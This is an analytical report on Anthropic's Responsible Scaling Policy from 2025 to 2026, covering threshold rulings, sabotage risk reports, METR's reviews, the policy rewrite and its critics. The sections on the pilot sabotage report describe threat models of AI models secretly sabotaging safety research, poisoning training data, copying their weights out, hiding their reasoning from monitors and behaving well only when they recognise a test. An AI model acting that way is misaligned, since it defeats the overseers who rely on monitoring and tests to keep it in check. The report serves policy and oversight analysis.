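But the delay weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. If a trial shows that an old model gives novices little help, a newer and more capable one might still help them a lot. If a trial shows that the old model is dangerous, its successors almost certainly are too, so the result is useful even when it is late. The delay therefore explains why Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but not why it could not show that the risk was high. The small number of people who finished and the modest effect explain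 that better, and they would have left the result ambiguous even if it had appeared the day after the last session.

Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. He expects a long "grey zone" in which companies can't show that their models are safe and nobody can yet convince the world that they are dangerous. This expectation shaped the 2026 rewrite of the policy.

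Anthropic could stay in that zone with ASL-3. The protections accounted for about 1% of computing costs and one refusal in 2,000 conversations, so it had little reason to press for an answer. A requirement to pause training would be far harder to sustain on the same evidence, since the burden would grow with every month the question stayed open.

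## Research automation thresholds under the same policy, March 2025 to February 2026

While the biological threshold stayed unresolved, Anthropic's models were getting closer to the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. In March 2025, Version 2.1 of the policy separated two levels of this ability, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, which stayed in force until the 2026 rewrite.

### Definitions and requirements

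The table gives the definitions and requirements that Anthropic set out in Version 2.2.

| Threshold | Definition | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | A model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Security at the ASL-3 level and an affirmative case |
| AI R&D-5 | A model can "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Security at the ASL-4 level or higher; Anthropic also expected to require an affirmative case |

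An affirmative case is a written argument that must identify the most immediate risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and explain how Anthropic has reduced those risks to acceptable levels. The evidence can cover the model's abilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

Only AI R&D-5 comes with a number. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the leading models grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It multiplied a factor of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. A model crosses the threshold if it can cause two years' worth of that growth in a single year:

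$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35, \qquad 35^2 = 1{,}225 \approx 1{,}000$$

The factor of 3 is an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. With a factor of 2, yearly growth would be about 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold. The calculation is also about the world's most capable model, whoever builds it, so Anthropic would have to work out how much of any acceleration its own model had caused.

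AI R&D-4 has no such number, and the word "fully" makes the threshold hard to reach. A model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's work would not cross it, even if it made the whole team much faster.

### What was left to trigger after May 2025

Once Anthropic had put Opus 4 under ASL-3, a model with the same protections could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold without stricter security or misuse standards. The participant who corrected Anthropic's employee in the discussion of Obsolete's article pointed this out, and found only one added requirement, the affirmative case.

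The policy text largely supports this reading. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, which was already in force, and no Deployment Standard. Anthropic would also have had to confirm that the model was sufficiently far from AI R&D-5, and a smaller model still under ASL-2 would have needed ASL-3 security. The participant was more worried about misuse than misalignment at this threshold, and the policy added no safeguards against misuse there. The ASL-3 filters block weapons-related content and would not stop a customer from misusing an automated researcher.

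The names added to the confusion. In the *System Card* for Opus 4, Anthropic called the same threshold "ASL-4 autonomy".

An affirmative case could still have been demanding, because Anthropic would have had to show that the risks were acceptable and, if its monitoring was too weak to support that claim, improve the monitoring first. The case could also have delayed a release, because the policy lists it among the required safeguards for AI R&D-4 and allows Anthropic to deploy a model above a threshold only once those safeguards are in place. The policy gives examples of temporary substitutes for missing filters and missing security, but none for a missing affirmative case. A late case could not have caused a pause in training, however, because a pause depends only on the Security Standard.

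### Opus 4: a comfortable ruling

Anthropic's policy allowed a shortcut for ruling out both research thresholds. A model that could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours could not be near either threshold. Anthropic called the ability to do these tasks a checkpoint and aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached it. Activating ASL-3 because of biological weapons risk also met that goal.

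Opus 4 passed one of the two checkpoint tests and failed the other, so the harder tests of AI research mattered.

| Test | Mark set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: 42 difficult software problems | More than half solved | 16.6 solved on average |
| Checkpoint: removing near-duplicates from a data file | 20% of attempts succeed | 32.6% |
| Speeding up low-level code | 4 to 100 times faster, depending on the variant | 72.65 times in the best run, but below the mark on the hard variant |
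| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster on average | 2.99 times |
| Training a four-legged robot to move, easier version | 1.0 | 1.25 in one run, generally well below 1.0 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of test cases | 64% of basic and 9% of advanced cases |
| Scaled-down versions of real research projects | Below 0.6 rules out AI R&D-4 | 0.355 |
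| Survey of technical staff | Under half say it could replace a junior researcher, and a median productivity boost below 3 times | 0 of 4 said it could |

The research projects are the best evidence because they resemble the work of Anthropic's own researchers, and a model that failed most of them could not do an entry-level job. Opus 4 scored 0.355, far below the cutoff of 0.6 and also below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.440. Anthropic had tuned the prompts mainly for the older model, so the result may understate what Opus 4 could do, though probably not by enough to put it at the cutoff.

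The survey adds little by itself because it had only four respondents, though each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. If half of all researchers at the company had thought the model could replace a junior colleague, there would still have been a one-in-sixteen chance that four picked at random would all say it could not. Anthropic also did not report the median productivity boost, which was part of the test. The other results were so far below their cutoffs that Anthropic could have made the same ruling without the survey.

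### A trial run of the affirmative case

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 would require. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company had never prepared a complete one and wanted to find the difficulties before the policy made it compulsory. Opus 4 was below the threshold, so no decision under the policy depended on the result.

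The report covers sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its argument has three steps.

1. They listed nine routes to disaster, such as tampering with safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying the model's weights to an outside server.
2. They collected evidence on what Opus 4 can do, whether it has dangerous goals, and how likely staff and monitoring systems would be to catch it.
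3. They argued for each route separately that the evidence leaves only a low risk.

Anthropic (2025) concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It relied on three general claims about Opus 4: the model is unreliable on complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. Protection was weakest against a leak of the company's secrets, which was also the route furthest removed from a catastrophe.

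In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025), the report's lead author, said the team had originally planned three independent arguments, each enough to establish safety by itself: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, it does not intend to, and the company would catch it if it tried. None quite worked, because models can already do considerable harm if nobody is watching, nobody can rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and no leading developer has all the monitoring it would need. The final report therefore had to combine partial evidence of all three kinds.

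The obligation would be harder to meet for a model that could fully replace a junior researcher. Such a model would be reliable on long tasks, so Anthropic could no longer cite unreliability on those tasks, as it did for Opus 4. Its argument would have to depend more on the evidence about goals and monitoring. Anthropic expected to need substantially stronger safeguards and alignment tests for models beyond the threshold. It estimated that automated monitoring of most internal use could cut the risk more than tenfold if the monitor could also interrupt the model. Such a system would take engineering work as well as writing, so meeting the AI R&D-4 obligation would take more work than the short entry in the policy suggests.

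### METR's review of the pilot

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, received the unredacted report and could ask Anthropic for more evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports the conclusion that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. It also lists nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier draft.

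Two of METR's significant objections concerned hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic argued that a model with a deceptive plan would reveal it there. METR thought training could teach a model to conceal bad motives without ever writing about them. A model might also learn, without writing about it, to recognise a test and behave well during it, which would undermine the alignment results. METR's remaining significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

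METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. Its agreement therefore supports the conclusion about Opus 4 more than it supports the method.

The review also turned up a mistake. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. If the report had stayed internal, the mistake would probably have gone uncorrected.

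METR planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It also could not verify the company's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

### How long the pilot took

The report's evidence cutoff was 20 August 2025, the day METR began its official review. Anthropic finalised the text 67 days later, on 26 October, and that period covers only review and revision. Bowman said the whole project took about six months, even though the company had already been working on such arguments for more than two years.

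The team spent most of the last several months gathering information. It had to talk to hundreds of people to find out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. Karnofsky, who co-wrote the report, gave a similar explanation for the time it took to put the ASL-3 filters into production. Bowman and colleagues also put completeness ahead of speed, so a team working to a deadline might have finished sooner.

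Anthropic did not hold any release for the pilot report, which appeared 159 days after Opus 4 went on sale. By then the company had also released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the report covered Opus 4.1 but not the other two. The report, Anthropic's first affirmative case, was therefore already out of date for the company's newest models when it was published. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than the models the team had studied, and both it and Haiku 4.5 were better at noticing that they were being tested.

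### Opus 4.5: a harder ruling and a promise

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 on 24 November 2025, less than a month after the pilot report. The company again ruled out AI R&D-4, but said in the system card that this was becoming harder to do with confidence. The automated tests were mostly saturated by then, and a staff survey had become an important part of the evidence. One outside critic agreed with the ruling but wrote that the system card alone would have left them much less sure. Their confidence rested largely on independent measurements and on the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big jump from earlier models.

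According to its later description, Anthropic responded by promising that every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 would get a sabotage risk report that met the policy's AI R&D-4 standard. Anthropic wanted to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

This was a sensible answer to a test that no longer worked, because the company could do the required work without first settling the question. But the promise began with the next model, so it excluded Opus 4.5, the model that had prompted it. The pilot report had not covered the less capable Sonnet 4.5 either. Anthropic restated the promise on its policy page in February 2026 without mentioning a deadline, so a report could come after a model's release.

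### Opus 4.6: sixteen employees

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and determined that this model, too, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It acknowledged that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies an internal survey of 16 staff members as the main evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work were saturated, so the company relied primarily on the survey for both this ruling and its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

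A survey of 16 people is less affected by chance than one of four. The more serious weakness is that all the respondents worked for the company whose release depended on their answers. But they were also well placed to judge, since the threshold refers to a job at Anthropic and few outsiders know what that job involves. A fairer procedure might have let an outside body choose the respondents and see their individual answers.

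The blogger thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had gone ahead based on a staff survey after its methods for ruling out the threshold had stopped working. In the second part of the review, thezvi still considered the release under ASL-3 correct. The complaint was that the process was breaking down and could not be trusted to give the right answer for a future, stronger model.

### The same pattern as ASL-3, with a different order

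As with biological weapons in May 2025, Anthropic's tests no longer gave clear results, and the company did work that crossing the threshold would require without finding that a model had crossed it. In May 2025, the policy required the protections at launch because Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. But in February 2026, Anthropic declared that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, so the sabotage report was voluntary under the policy and the company could publish it after launch.

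Anthropic published the sabotage report on 10 February, after the Opus 4.6 system card, which it was already correcting on 6 February.

| | Pilot report on Opus 4 | Report on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 28 October 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| Time after the model's release | 159 days | At least 4 days |
| Time to prepare | About six months | No published figure; 78 days after the promise |
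| METR's review published | Same day | 12 March 2026, 30 days later |
| Did the release wait for the report? | No | No |

Shortly after the Opus 4.5 launch, Bowman said his team was starting on its next report. If that was the Opus 4.6 report, it took at most about 78 days, less than half as long as the pilot.

The policy treated a model that Anthropic could not clear like one that had crossed the threshold, so whether Opus 4.6 should have waited depends on how sure Anthropic was that the model had not crossed it. Anthropic's admission that the ruling was difficult does not contradict its determination, because a difficult ruling can still be justified. But if Anthropic had treated its doubts as it did in May 2025, the affirmative case would have become a required safeguard, and on the most natural reading of the policy, the model could not have gone on sale without one. Anthropic would also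 have had to show that the model was far enough from AI R&D-5, for which it had no finished security standard.

The practical difference may have been small here, since the report appeared within days of the launch. It would have been larger if the company had also needed to wait for outside review. METR received a draft of the internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report that included five passages redacted from the public one. Its assessment covered the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. The improvements from the review therefore reached the report about a month after customers started using the model.

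METR's review of the separate argument, based on the staff survey, about automated research took even longer. METR (2026) published it on 8 May, after Anthropic had replaced the threshold that the survey was meant to show had not been reached.

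## The 2026 policy rewrite and the dispute over what ASL-3 showed

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had activated ASL-3. The new policy, version 3.0, kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped the commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities.

### What Anthropic now promises

Version 3.0 lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors separately from those it thinks every leading developer would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not promise to adopt the second set alone. As GovAI explains, its main justification is a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops to build safeguards may fall behind less careful ones.

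The table compares Version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The thresholds in the two versions correspond only roughly. SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights.

| Danger | Required by Version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in Version 3.4 | Recommended for the whole industry |
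|---|---|---|---|
| Novices making known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Well-funded teams making novel weapons | ASL-4, not yet specified | Protections of ASL-3 strength on a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | A similar argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
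| Automated AI research | Security at ASL-4 or higher for AI R&D-5 | Security research, complete logs of AI development, alignment tests, better internal red-teaming and Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and misaligned models, probably with security near SL4 |

Anthropic kept the protections it had already built but withdrew its unconditional promise of much stronger ones. It also stopped requiring a separate affirmative case, although its new Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

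Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. In it, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's case for continuing relies partly on the risk that competitors create anyway, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if that comparison plays a major role in the decision.

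A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By 2 April, Anthropic had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. It also aimed to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, and had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached that goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. These results show that goals can produce work on time even without a threat of stopping. However, Anthropic chose goals it thought were achievable, and the one on security projects required only that it start them.

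### When Anthropic would still delay a model

The rewritten policy keeps a duty to delay in an appendix on competitors. The duty applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the research automation threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

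Under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one competitor is close, or if it cannot tell how close its competitors are. Version 2.2, by contrast, required Anthropic to apply the stricter protections when it could not tell whether a model was past a threshold.

The older policy was also conditional, because Anthropic could weaken its strong default protections if competitors did not follow. GovAI points out that the first version had limited this exception to an "extreme emergency". Anthropic now starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is similar.

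Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, clarified that Anthropic may pause in any other circumstances it considers appropriate, a freedom it would have had anyway.

### Doubling the rate of progress

Version 3.0 merged AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 into a single threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers found this ambiguous because it could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic confirmed in Version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities.

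Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for novel weapons and the rules on when Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis of a single model.

Under Version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the research threshold in either of two ways:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five;
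- it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. As with AI R&D-5, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly growth factor, so in Anthropic's example a baseline of 9-fold improvement a year becomes 81-fold.

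Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily have this effect, because progress does not rise in proportion to research effort. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while capabilities were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The first figure comes from interviews and informal polls, so it is much less reliable than the second, which METR calculated from benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

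The new threshold is in some ways easier to meet than AI R&D-5. Anthropic can meet it based on what it expects, before any one model has caused the acceleration, and automation's role only has to be plausible.

### The threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold on 10 November 2026, 259 days after Version 3.0 took effect. Eight days earlier, it had written in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based its determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the system card for its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements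 can be true, because the prospectus is about the company's future progress and the system card is about one model.

METR had published its findings on 5 November, between the two filings. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

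Under Version 2.2, the same situation could have forced Anthropic to stop training, because the AI R&D-5 threshold required ASL-4 security. A forecast about future models would not have counted as crossing that threshold, but METR's view of the July models suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to show they were below it.

Version 3.4 required no automatic pause. Anthropic had already completed the red-teaming goal listed for this threshold and started the security projects. It must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model. But the definition of that term is written for a *model* that crosses the threshold, whereas Anthropic had met the threshold through the company's expected progress. It is therefore unclear whether the November determination triggered the outside review.

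### ASL-3 as a success

Anthropic presented ASL-3 as evidence that its original approach had partly worked. It had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as launch requirements and that other companies would copy the policy, and it judged that both had happened to a useful degree. It had developed better classifiers because it needed to comply, and it had found the standard as a whole feasible at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons.

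Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was disappointed. It could adopt protections because it was unsure about a model, but that uncertainty was a weak argument for others to do the same. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped.

Anthropic concluded that it might be impossible for the company to reach the next levels alone. It could have written easy requirements for ASL-4 but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy. To illustrate the difficulty, it cited RAND's finding that SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". This finding supports dropping the ASL-4 requirement less than it appears to, because the security that Anthropic recommends for automated research is close to SL4, and GovAI also equates the old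 ASL-4 security standard with SL4. The case for dropping the requirement therefore depends on how long SL4 would take and how much it would cost, and Anthropic estimated neither.

### Why the next level gave the wrong incentives

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, draws a more mixed lesson in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He considers the work against misuse a partial success and the security work a mixture of success and failure. He thinks a public goal that is ambitious, achievable and clearly worth reaching works as a "forcing function", making an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. By his account, resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be achievable, but ASL-3 security was either unambitious or unrealistic, depending on how staff interpreted it, and the goals for ASL-4 were far out of reach. The company had based all these goals on what would make the risk low, without first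 asking what it could do in the time available.

His argument that the old policy distorted risk assessment has five steps.

1. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years.
2. Securing the weights against state attackers by then would require a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions that slowed the company just as much.
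3. A pause by one company would achieve little, because the evidence of danger would not convince others and competitors would carry on.
4. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore be extremely damaging to Anthropic and have little visible public benefit.
5. Staff were consequently under great pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time.

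Karnofsky writes that he felt the pressure, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Admitting to the pressure is awkward for an employee, so his account is good evidence that it existed. But the account cannot show whether the pressure changed any decision, and he also uses it to argue for a policy he designed.

The ASL-4 goals did not produce the urgency that ASL-3 had produced. Karnofsky describes a choice between pursuing long shots that would probably waste effort and making gradual improvements while hoping the requirement would not apply soon.

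The events of November 2026 fit his argument. Once a declaration no longer required Anthropic to stop, the company made one based on its expectations, without waiting for proof. But METR had just published its findings, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to disclose anything important it knows, so the lighter duties may not explain the declaration.

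Another way to deal with the distortion is to keep the duty strict but have an outside body decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The pressure arises because the company makes that decision itself and would bear the consequences of a crossing. Karnofsky supports outside review but thought it too early to require it widely. Reviewers would gain great influence over a company that could not easily answer them in public without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. These problems call for care in choosing reviewers, but they also weaken the case for trusting the company's own assessment.

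Some employees wondered whether the Roadmap would be as effective without the threat of a delay. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mostly because staff knew that leadership publicly supported a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. For example, after Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, staff who wanted to change how the filters worked were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The ASL-3 activation cannot show whether he is right, because missing the goal in 2025 could have both embarrassed Anthropic publicly and forced it to hold back a model.

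### A commitment that can be rewritten

Critics mainly object that a condition is not a commitment if the company can rewrite it before it takes effect. Anthropic kept its promise on ASL-3, which proved manageable, but it had narrowed the insider requirement eight days before releasing Opus 4. It then dropped the ASL-4 requirements before any model triggered them. On this view, the episode shows only that Anthropic will accept a small burden.

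In the first long reply to Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced with *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter added that Anthropic had encouraged people to expect more. The commenter wrote that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands, and called the change a meaningful breach of a promise. The commenter also recalled warning for years that security against state hackers was unachievable, and said employees had dismissed the warning. If that account is accurate, Anthropic misjudged a difficulty that outsiders had pointed out, and the discovery that ASL-4 was unrealistic was less surprising than the rewrite implies.

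The same commenter questioned whether ASL-3 had succeeded at all, since they believed anyone could jailbreak any model in about ten hours. They admitted spending only about five hours on the question, and the public tests suggest jailbreaking takes longer. In Anthropic's public challenge of early 2025, full success took an average of 50 hours. But even 50 hours would be a small part of the months that Anthropic expects a weapons project to take.

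Other readers argued that people had relied on the promise to pause when choosing careers. One rejected the idea that a careful developer must keep up with careless ones. In this reader's view, a developer is careful only as long as it behaves carefully, so if it moves as fast as the others, the argument for letting it stay in front no longer holds.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a later exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin put the loss of the commitment to slow or stop on a list of reasons to doubt the company. Amodei answered with a list of his own that included very strict biology filters and the delayed release of its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that Anthropic paid substantially for these choices but thinks that circumstances forced its hand in several cases. The filters are the weakest item on Amodei's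 list as far as ASL-3 is concerned, because Anthropic itself called the cost of that standard reasonable.

Karnofsky and the LessWrong commenter both think that the ASL-4 security goals were unachievable in the time available, and neither expected Anthropic to halt development to meet them. The dispute is over what a company should do when it cannot build the protections it believes a model needs. The critics want it to stop, or at least to accept the consequences of openly breaking its promise. Karnofsky wants it to reduce the risk as far as it can, publish its assessment and remain free to continue.

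GovAI was initially closer to the critics but came to cautiously favour the rewrite. They compared three options: keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the exception for competitors, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because using the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. They still worried that other companies would weaken their policies in turn, and that reporting unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than pausing. They argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should also press harder for regulation.

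### How Anthropic's staff answered

Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a central aim of such policies and that the original proposal, which he developed with METR in 2023, included an exception for competitors. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. An employee whose earlier statements critics had quoted argued instead that the old text did specify when the company would pause, but that the strategy depended on governments turning such policies into law, which now looked very unlikely.

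Karnofsky also rejected the charge that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, saying that he had begun pushing for the new version in February 2025 and that the process took a year. A process that long does make the policy harder to change. But he was also already seeking a different kind of policy three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the rewrite cannot have begun as a lesson from the activation.

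Some readers asked why Anthropic had not kept the old commitment until it had to use the exception. Karnofsky thought teams could not follow two incompatible plans, and that changing the policy at the last moment, which might come soon, would send a worse signal to other companies. The November declaration supports his concern about timing. But under the 2023 proposal, a company that used the exception had to tell its employees, board and government that its scaling was no longer safe. The rewrite let Anthropic avoid that announcement. Karnofsky expects the announcement would have looked like a false alarm, but nobody can test that now.

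Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing, reports that the 2 November prospectus also warned investors that Anthropic might rewrite the policy again, and that the company had in the past noticed an acceleration only after it happened.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this system compulsory. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

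SB 53 makes a published framework legally binding while it is in effect, but the developer writes the framework and can weaken it. The duty to justify changes would not have stopped the February rewrite, since Anthropic published its reasons the same day. The law also does not require a developer to hold back a model if the framework fails to contain the model's risks.

It is also unclear how far the law applies to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate documents, chiefly its Frontier Compliance Framework. If the law covers only that framework, Anthropic could break a promise in the RSP without breaching its legal duty to follow a framework. thezvi reports that Calvin considers the compliance framework weaker than the RSP and objects that it contains no binding rules on internal deployment. That gap matters most for automated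 research, which a company can carry out with models it never releases. The law also gives developers a reason to write undemanding rules, because it penalises them for breaking the rules they set themselves.

One reader asked Karnofsky what kind of regulation would have prevented the rewrite, and pointed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code commits developers to proceed only if they determine that systemic risks are acceptable. This is closer to a duty to stop than anything in SB 53, but developers judge the risks themselves, using methods much like those in their own safety policies.

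Federal rules could also override California's. According to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for AI legislation. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei offered these principles as a minimum and opposed any broad override of state laws.

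## Later safeguards and pauses, July 2025 to late 2026

Eight weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI made a similar decision about one of its products. OpenAI's counterpart to the Responsible Scaling Policy is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework has High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI commits to stronger safeguards at each level.

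### Two precautionary ratings at OpenAI

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines web research, a remote browser and a terminal for running code, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the rating precautionary. Test scores had risen but were weak evidence. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the agent answered four of ten questions correctly on a hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

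The safeguards were active at launch. According to Fortune (2025), the agent refused requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and other systems flagged suspicious requests for expert review. In June, 17 to 46 days before the release, OpenAI had announced that its models were approaching the High level. It did not say that it had held the launch until the safeguards were ready.

The security half of the decision is harder to assess. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review by the writer behind the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, objected that OpenAI had not said whether the security controls for a High model were in place. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. Anthropic had at least published which attackers its security standard covered, though it narrowed the list at the last minute.

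OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5. By November 2026, it had determined that its newest models met the High threshold in biology. Nine months after launching Opus 4, Anthropic had still not determined whether the model met the ASL-3 threshold.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can remotely break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI had begun planning as though every new model might reach this level after it saw an earlier coding model's results in November 2025, which gave it up to about three months to prepare. The general release went ahead with extra safeguards.

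As with the Opus 4 activation, doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards for both ratings, and the safeguards were ready. Anthropic is therefore not the only company to have made this kind of decision. But neither case shows what a developer does when its safeguards are late.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned weapons and automated research, not hacking, so the restriction was voluntary.

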